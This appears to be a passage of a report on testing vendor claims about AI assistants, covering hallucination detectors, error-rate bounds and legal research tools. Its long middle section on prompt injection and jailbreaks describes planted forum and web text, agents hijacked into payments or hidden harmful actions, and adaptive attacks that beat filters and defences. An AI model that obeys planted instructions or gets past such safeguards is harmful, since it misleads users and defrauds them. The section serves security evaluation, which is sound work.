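Some of the high scores elsewhere probably come from testing on artificial errors. A researcher can build a test quickly by having a model write wrong answers on purpose, but these may be easier to spot than the errors models make naturally. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on both kinds. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. All five scored above 0.8 on artificial errors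 and below 0.7 on natural ones.

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found an even larger gap for a checker that mainly compares numerical representations of meaning. The checker caught 95.8% of artificial errors without flagging any good answers. On 300 real responses from several models, it caught 94.5% of errors but also flagged 87.7% of the good answers. A vendor could advertise either result as "catches 95% of hallucinations".

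### The checker's own errors

A language model used as a checker can misread a passage just as the assistant can, and the two may make the same mistake. Răduță and colleagues point out that if the search retrieves a convincing but wrong passage, both may accept it.

When a vendor combines several checks, the share of errors that escape them all depends on how much their misses overlap. Răduță and colleagues say this share is the product of the shares that each check misses, which is true only if the checks miss errors independently. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, 4% escape both when their misses are independent, but 20% escape when they miss the same ones.

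Checkers that look for disagreement in meaning between repeated answers can't detect a hallucination when all the answers mean the same thing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study at the bank BNY, examined such methods on seven sets of questions, usually with ten answers from a model to each question. Among the questions with hallucinated answers, the share on which all the sampled answers meant roughly the same thing ranged from 39% to 99%.

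The choice of checker can change which product looks better. For answers given without the instruction to use only the material, Mohammadi's Haiku judge scored Haiku ten points above Llama, while the Sonnet judge's scores for the same answers showed no clear difference. Mohammadi also hand-marked 30 parts of the answers given with the instruction, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 and the Sonnet judge on 22. Most disagreements were about small additions to otherwise correct answers, and some of the mistakes were Mohammadi's own.

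For these reasons, a vendor needs to measure its checker's miss rate on answers that people have marked carefully. Otherwise, the vendor can repeat the mistake made in the CV study. In the broadband example, the checker blocks every answer it flags as unsupported. If the vendor then uses the same checker to measure the error rate of the 734 delivered answers, and the checker gives the same results again, the measured error rate will be zero, although 12 answers are wrong. With a known miss rate, the vendor could at least correct its estimate.

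Some developers do publish such figures. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports that one of the project's detection methods misses nearly half of hallucinations when used alone, and that the project added a second model for this reason.

### Testing a claimed reduction

Vendors have good reason to include these measures. In the experiments, a short instruction removed most invented answers, and good documents let small models answer many questions they could not answer from memory. Even an imperfect checker can remove most of the remaining errors. A buyer can also test a claimed reduction in errors, provided the vendor states what it compared the product with.

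The broadband company could write 100 questions that its help articles answer and 100 that they don't, then run all 200 with and without the instruction. Employees would count the wrong answers and refusals in the first group and the invented answers in the second. They should also include a few questions for which the help article is out of date, because in Setiawan's experiment the instruction worked much less well when the supplied text was wrong.

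Since the company cannot edit the system prompt, it would have to ask the vendor to run both versions and hand over the answers.

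## Tests by people trying to make the product fail

A trial with 200 staff-written questions would measure the broadband assistant's ordinary errors but reveal little about the errors an attacker could cause, because attackers choose the input and can keep trying until something works.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get around a model's safety training. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into text that the model will read, as the stranger did on the broadband forum. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found such text outside laboratories, hidden on websites and meant to manipulate AI agents (models that can take actions) into making cryptocurrency payments.

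### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance that all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 5% with 50 attempts and about 95% with 3,000.

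The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent. The value of p has to come from attacks, because the error rate on typical questions might be far higher or far lower.

Sending the same text again may not count as a new attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the text or because the product's responses vary. At temperature 0, an attacker would therefore usually need a new wording each time, but a wording that worked once would be more likely to keep working.

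Some targets are also much harder than others. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack tests, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, as one would expect if some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at each scenario would succeed only in that one.

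In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to weaken the safety training of open models. This matters mainly to people who run a model themselves, since a stranger on the broadband forum cannot change the vendor's settings. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker's success rose with the number of attempts, regularly enough to be forecast from a tenth of the samples. They fitted a power law, in which success keeps rising but ever more slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

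The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next attempt.

### Defences that had reported low failure rates

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues used attackers that changed their approach in response to the defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

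Two of the defences resemble what the broadband vendor might write in its system prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model its developers had trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for known attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

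The team also tested four filters that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacking program received the filter's score after every attempt, information a stranger on a forum would not have.

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The participants' 100% success rate measures what a large group can find rather than what a typical person can do.

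The study gave attackers ample computing power because it aimed to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, even when the attacks fail. The less effort the attackers made, the weaker a low failure rate is as evidence of robustness.

### Results on newer models

Developers have since made some models much harder to manipulate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

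The competitors' success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so a vendor could report either 0.5% or 35% for the same results. The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as a ceiling on what an attacker could achieve in one turn.

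Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its September 2026 report on tests of the model, includes results from both a fixed and an adaptive test. The fixed test used 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions. For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios. Anthropic ran the adaptive test with and without probes, which inspect incoming text for planted instructions.

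| Model | Fixed test: success within 15 attempts | Adaptive test: successful attempts | Scenarios broken, out of 40 | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 | 11 |

Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed test, but Opus 5 did best on the adaptive one. The fixed test also covered non-coding tasks, but these do not explain the gap, since Fable 5.1's rate on the coding attacks alone was only 0.3%. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. It also says the adaptive test favours the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target so well and risk detection with each attempt.

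In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested models against a stronger attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen cooperating AI agents shared up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, trying to make a model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request. When Gemini 4 Argon powered the agents, they succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three leading open-weight models. Against Gemini 4 Argon itself, the most resistant model tested, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320.

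When the attacking agents used less capable Gemini models, they found almost nothing that worked against Argon in 150 attempts. A tester who used only those models could have reported that Argon resisted every attack.

These results describe models rather than products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, and the actions were mostly harmless. In a smaller test, they left the protections on for an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. An existing public attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and their own version succeeded in 6 with up to 25 attempts. The scenarios and attackers differed from those in the larger test, so the lower figures do not show how much the protections helped.

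Results also depend on what the product does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as they used a web browser. None of the 140 multi-step attacks or 40 recreations of published techniques worked. This is evidence that casual attackers now have a harder time. But the paper does not conclude that the models are unattackable, and suggests that hand-written imitations of known attacks may resemble what the models have learned to reject.

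The broadband forum post is meant to make the assistant state something false, which may be easier than making an agent take a harmful action. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text in documents used for compliance paperwork. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% on the much older GPT-4o, but attacks meant to falsify content succeeded in every trial on GPT-4o.

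An attack can also do damage even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of trials, but the share of tasks it completed usefully fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when planted text was present. A vendor that counts only the trials in which attackers took control would miss most of that loss.

### Whether anyone can prevent it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a warning that it may be impossible to prevent prompt injection completely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a badly built website runs text from a visitor as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately,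 so that the database never runs data as a command.

A language model has no such separation, since it receives both as text. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or they can mark which text is data, but David C describes these methods as attempts to impose a distinction the technology lacks. He concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully solve the problem. His argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, but the results of the adaptive tests are consistent with it.

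He advises reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions. They recommend "default-deny", under which software blocks every action not expressly allowed.

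### Raising the attacker's cost

Vendors can reply that a defence does not have to be perfect. A determined burglar with unlimited time could get past most locks, but locks still deter most burglaries. Similarly, several layers of defence can make an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed.

Anthropic's figures support this. The attacker needed about 11 attempts per success against Fable 5.1 without probes and about 49 with them. The extra failures give the defender more chances to notice the attack, and David C recommends logging enough information to detect them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing effort to find and repair weaknesses in its web-browsing agent before criminals use them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5.6 Sol with the help of an automated attacker, and credited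 this with a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of the argument. They call filters useful because they block unsophisticated attacks, but limited because adaptive attackers still got through when the team combined several filters. As with output checks, adding filters helps less when they miss the same attacks.

Attacks may also take less effort than the number of attempts suggests, because an attacker can reuse one that works. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Attackers can also practise on a different product, where the target's vendor will not see their failures. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attackers can now also delegate the work to AI agents, which improve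 as the models do.

### What a security claim would need

The claim that a product "resists 99% of attacks" gives a buyer little to rely on. The vendor would also have to describe the assumed attacker, including what that person can read, write and observe. For the broadband assistant, this might be a stranger who can post on the forum and ask the assistant questions but cannot see the system prompt. The vendor should also report how much effort and skill went into the test, the number of attempts per scenario, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

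The testers should be outsiders, free to adapt their attacks to the defences and rewarded for breaking them. They should attack the product as sold, with its filters and permissions, because the model alone may be easier or harder to break. Such tests are becoming more common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that Reflection is sponsoring with other AI companies. The contest offers prizes for prompt injections against agents in the companies' production software.

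A claim that meets these conditions might read: "In October, an outside firm posing as forum users made 200 adaptive attempts in each of 40 scenarios against the current version. It succeeded in three scenarios." A buyer could reasonably conclude that an attacker with similar access and effort would fail in most such scenarios, but not that a better-equipped attacker would. If one of the three failures exposed subscribers' bank details, those failures would matter more than the average result across scenarios.

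The buyer therefore also needs to know what the product can do once someone has manipulated it. David C endorses the rule that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An assistant reading a forum post should not be able to issue refunds or open customer records, whatever the post tells it to do. Ordinary software can enforce that limit even if the model obeys the attacker.

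Software could also block any phone number not on the broadband company's own list, which would stop the planted post from sending subscribers to a fraudster. The post might still lead the assistant to tell them that cancellation is free. The company could prevent this by removing the public forum from the assistant's sources, but the assistant would then lose any useful answers the forum contained.

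## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Each of the five kinds of claim needs its own evidence, but vendors often offer something else. For example, if an outside firm attacked the broadband assistant, the company would learn about the assistant's security but very little about how often it misreads an ordinary question.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | Common substitute |
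|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Runs at low temperature" | The exact model and its current settings, and supplier documentation that the model uses them | A phrase in a brochure or a slider on a screen |
| Absolute result | "Hallucination-free linked citations" | Software that checks every output for an exactly stated property and blocks failures | A description of the design, such as "relies on trusted content" |
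| Rate | "99% accurate" | The number of errors and of cases, with a full account of the test | A percentage with no count behind it |
| Comparison | "Less prone to hallucination" | Results for both products on the same questions, and the uncertainty in the difference | A contrast with unnamed tools |
| Security | "Resists prompt injection" | Adaptive attacks by outsiders on the product as sold, with the number of attempts | Encryption, or results against known attacks |

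Testing can refute an absolute claim but cannot prove one, because the next case may contain an error. A vendor whose only evidence is a test should therefore claim an error rate, and the size of the test limits how low a rate the vendor can justify.

### What a test with no errors supports

Suppose the broadband company draws n questions at random from its subscribers' messages, checks the assistant's answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, the same expression that gives the chance of n attacks all failing. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

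(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would produce no errors. When p is small, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 100 error-free answers, the formula gives 2.95% and this shortcut gives 3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to papers from 1934 and 1983.

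| Claim | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The last row shows the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations. An Ontario test of vendors used two recordings. Even if a product handled both without error, the result would support only a claim that its error rate is below 78%.

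*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models that translated written descriptions into a formal engineering language, revising their output until it passed an automatic check. All 604 cases eventually passed. The paper concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases like those tested, and it measures whether the output passed the check, not whether the translation was faithful.

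A good product can easily fail a test that allows no errors. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that if the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 error-free cases in a row is only about 22%. A vendor can instead plan a larger test that allows a few errors. To support a claim of "below 1%", the vendor would need 473 cases if the test allows one error, or 628 if it allows two.

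When a test does find errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which the test would find that few errors or fewer only 5% of the time. If the company finds two errors in 500 answers, the observed rate is 0.4%, but the upper bound is about 1.25%. A vendor that advertises "99.6% accurate" on this evidence is reporting its test correctly, but a buyer can't rule out an error rate three times as high.

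Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the standard formula for error bars usually makes the uncertainty look far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 50 right answers out of 50, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the bound above is 5.8%.

The bound also holds only if the vendor chose n in advance and reports every test. Suppose a product's true error rate is 1% and the vendor keeps running new 299-case tests until one shows no errors. Each test has about a 5% chance of showing none, so after 14 tests the vendor has about an even chance of having an error-free result to publish. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a developer keeps testing and checking the results until they look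 good enough to stop. Its bound on the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen remains valid however often the developer checks the results.

### Errors that the checkers miss

The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, they find them at a rate of 0.6p. A clean test then shows that 0.6p is below about 3/n, so p is below about 5/n. With 299 clean answers, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The company would need about 500 clean answers to support "below 1%", and about 500,000 to support "below one in 100,000".

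A catch rate of 60% is only an example. The review *For the record*, which covers research on software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to find. The missing exception in the broadband assistant's answer about cancelling is an omission of this kind.

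The company could estimate its reviewers' catch rate by adding 50 answers with known errors to the ones they check. If the reviewers caught 30, the estimate would be 60%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be 50%, which would raise the bound to 6/n. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were for the automatic detectors tested on artificial errors.

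An automated grader, usually another language model, makes a second kind of mistake by marking good answers as wrong. If s is the share of wrong answers it catches and f is the share of right answers it wrongly flags, then for a true error rate e:

share flagged = s × e + f × (1 − e)

e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this correction to a 1978 paper on measuring how common a condition is with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. In its main example, the grader catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. Without the correction, the measured error rate would be 11.2% for a product whose true rate is 2%, and 40% for one whose true rate is 50%.

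The correction recovers the 2%, since (11.2 − 10) / (70 − 10) is 0.02. But it needs accurate values for s and f, which have to come from answers that people have marked. If the company thought the grader wrongly flagged 11% of right answers instead of 10%, the corrected rate would be 0.3% instead of 2%. When a product is rarely wrong, a small mistake about the grader can be larger than the error rate the company is trying to measure.

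Lee and colleagues also asked whether people's time is better spent marking the product's answers directly or marking a sample to correct the grader. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, direct marking gave more precise results than any of the seven graders they examined. On an easier test, a corrected grader did better. Their formula implies that if a product is right 99% of the time, the grader must be right slightly more than 99% of the time, on both good and bad answers, to beat direct marking. The checkers described earlier, at around 76%, are well below that level.

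### Comparing two products

Suppose the company tries two assistants on the same 500 questions. Assistant A makes 10 errors and assistant B makes 20. Whether this is good evidence that A is better depends on how much the errors overlap. If both assistants got the same eight questions wrong, they differ on 14 questions, and B was wrong on 12 of those. Two equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If they had no errors in common, the split would be 20 to 10, and equally good assistants would produce one at least that uneven about 10% of the time. A buyer therefore needs the results for each question as well as the two totals.

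Even large tests can leave a ranking uncertain. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for the number of comparisons, chance could explain three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Only total scores were public, so the paper could not compare the models question by question, which might have confirmed more of the ranking. A vendor that advertises a one-point lead over a competitor would need to publish at least the question-by-question results.

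### What an error rate must specify

An error rate is meaningful only if the vendor says what counts as an error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied three definitions to the same 9,000 outputs from each model. The narrowest counted only harmful responses, the next added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. One model produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, so the choice of definition could change how the two compare.

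Severity matters too, because wrongly telling a subscriber that cancellation is free does more damage than misnaming a help article. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests, set separately for each use. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. One critical failure therefore equals six low-severity ones, which many buyers would consider far too lenient. Reporting the count at each severity level instead lets buyers apply their own weights. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency NIST, asks evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average.

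The unit used to count errors can change the error rate by a factor of twenty. Suppose the assistant drafts 500 letters of 20 sentences each, and 50 of the 10,000 sentences are wrong. The error rate per sentence is 0.5%. If each wrong sentence is in a different letter, 50 letters contain an error, or 10%. If each faulty letter contains five wrong sentences, only ten letters are faulty, or 2%. The vendor could advertise "99.5% accurate" in both cases, but a company that must correct every faulty letter would have five times as many to correct in the first case.

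Sentences in the same letter are also not independent, so treating 10,000 sentences as 10,000 separate tests makes the result look more certain than it is. Chandrahas cites work by Miller in which accounting for related cases made error bars more than three times as wide. Tripling the width of the error bars is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent cases.

The vendor should also explain how it chose the cases. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the test questions but not on the wider population. Neither measure covers a buyer with a different kind of question. If the vendor tested its assistant on neatly written questions about hotel bookings, the broadband company would learn little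 about how the assistant handles misspelt complaints about routers. A random sample of the company's own past questions would be much better.

Such a sample should include questions that the documents don't answer, in about the proportion that subscribers ask them. In Roig's tests, including such questions lowered one large Qwen model's score from 96% to 88%.

Vendors should report refusals separately from errors. If an assistant receives 1,000 questions, declines 600 and gets four of the other 400 wrong, it has erred on 0.4% of the questions it received but 1% of those it answered.

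A rate also applies only to the configuration that produced it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and the prompts. The company matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who serves it. The guidance also tells testers to keep tuning questions out of the final test, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Under this advice, the broadband vendor would not quote its accuracy on questions it used to improve its system prompt.

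*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for AI models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The study covered models rather than configured products, which have more settings to report.

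Even a perfect result is hard to interpret without a count of cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that "0%" without a number of cases or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures. Four failures in 1,000 attempts also round to 0%. The paper compared zero or near-zero results from several developers and found that the counts behind them covered different things. OpenAI's covered repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's covered separate tasks with 30 attempts at each.

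Repeated runs show whether a product answers consistently. Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in their tests of 14 models, because a single success may be luck. Repeated runs can also distinguish products that have the same average but fail differently. If a product always fails on the same questions, the vendor can fix or block those, but if the failures change from run to run, the vendor has no such list. Repeated runs don't replace new questions, however. If the assistant answers 30 questions correctly ten times each, the vendor has 300 correct answers but evidence about only 30 questions. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate for subscribers' questions in general is then about 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 different questions would give.

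A full statement of an error rate takes a paragraph: "We drew 1,000 questions at random from the customer's September messages, including 90 that its documents do not answer. The current version declined 120 and answered 880. Two people checked each answer against the documents. Four answers contained a false or unsupported statement, and one of those misstated a fee. The upper bound on the error rate is about 1% of answers, assuming the checkers missed nothing." A buyer could use that statement, for example to ask how often the checkers miss errors.

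### The cost of testing

The cost of such tests is mainly an argument against claiming one in 100,000, since a vendor that can't afford the evidence for that rate can still publish a more modest one. If a person needs three minutes to check an answer, 300,000 answers would take 15,000 hours, more than eight years of full-time work. The 299 answers needed for "below 1%" would take about 15 hours, which even a small vendor could afford.

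Testing the assistant and its output check separately, then multiplying their failure rates, does not reduce the amount of testing needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that component tests give no better guarantee than testing the whole system if the parts' failures may depend on each other in any way.

Sampling by severity makes better use of a limited number of checks. Suppose 5% of subscribers' questions are about fees, where errors do the most harm, and the company can check 600 answers. A random sample would contain about 30 fee questions, so even if the company found no errors, it could claim only that the error rate on fee questions is below 9.5%. If it instead checks 300 fee questions and 300 others and finds no errors, it can claim a rate below 1% for each group. The bound for the other questions rises from about 0.5% to about 1%, but errors on those questions matter less.

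To estimate the overall error rate from that sample, the company has to correct for the imbalance. Fee questions make up half of the sample but a twentieth of real traffic, so each error on a fee question counts as 0.1 errors and each error on any other question counts as 1.9. Li and colleagues show that their method works with this kind of weighting, provided the tester knows how the sample differs from real use.

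Automated graders can save people time if people audit them. In an experiment on records of coding agents, Li and colleagues aimed to test until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure was below 10%. When every session had a trusted label, of the kind that would normally come from a person, the test needed 3,045 sessions on average. When an automated grader labelled the sessions and the test used trusted labels only for audits, it needed 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. Another way of combining the grader with trusted labels needed 3,297 of those labels, more than the 3,045 needed without a grader, so the saving depends on the method.

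Forecasting requires even less testing but is less certain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that scores each query's risk on a continuous scale and projects how the risk will grow as the number of queries increases. The method can estimate failures at the scale of real use from a far smaller test, but only if the pattern in the test continues at that scale.

Monitoring after launch spreads the cost over time and uses real questions. If the broadband company checked 25 randomly chosen answers a week, it would have checked 1,300 after a year, and finding no errors would support a claim that the error rate is below 0.23%. It shouldn't rely on complaints instead, because a subscriber who receives a plausible wrong answer may never find out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) concludes from three workshops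 and a review of 87 papers that monitoring is necessary because tests before launch can't reproduce real conditions. It also reports a lack of agreed standards, high costs and risks to users' privacy. One workshop participant said that measuring the uncertainty in monitoring results was extremely important but "ignored".

Monitoring finds errors only after subscribers have received them, so it can't justify a claim the vendor makes on launch day. It is also too slow to support the lowest error rates that vendors claim. If the assistant answers 20,000 questions a month, the vendor would have to check every answer for 15 months and find no errors to support "below one in 100,000". By then the vendor may well have changed the model, and the earlier answers would no longer be direct evidence about the product on sale.

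## Independent tests of products on sale and errors found in use

Buyers cannot easily check a vendor's monitoring, so they may look for evidence from outsiders. Researchers and journalists test products on sale, and courts and newspapers record errors made in use. A test can give an error rate, but only for one version of a product on the questions the testers chose. A record of errors proves that a failure can happen but gives no rate, because nobody knows how many answers the product got right. Much of the evidence of both kinds concerns legal software.

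### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products that legal publishers were selling to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers, whereas the other two search cases and statutes. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

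The researchers assembled 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a court opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. Except for one question they had already tried, the researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong.

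They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources. They counted refusals, and correct answers that cited nothing, as incomplete. The last column of the table gives hallucinated answers as a share of all complete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
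|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate matches that of Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the whole set, but when the two Thomson Reuters products answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. That comparison may still favor the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more.

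Many of the errors involved real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation satisfied LexisNexis's narrow promise about linked citations, but the answer was wrong. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the Supreme Court when the court had held the opposite. It also reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

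The products failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. One of Westlaw's safeguards may also have made errors harder to catch. The tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law but left the sentences that relied on them.

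If the 202 questions are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's tool. Grading adds some uncertainty, since a fourth person who independently graded 48 of the responses agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word stayed the same, about 31% of its complete answers would contain an error, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

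### The vendors' objections

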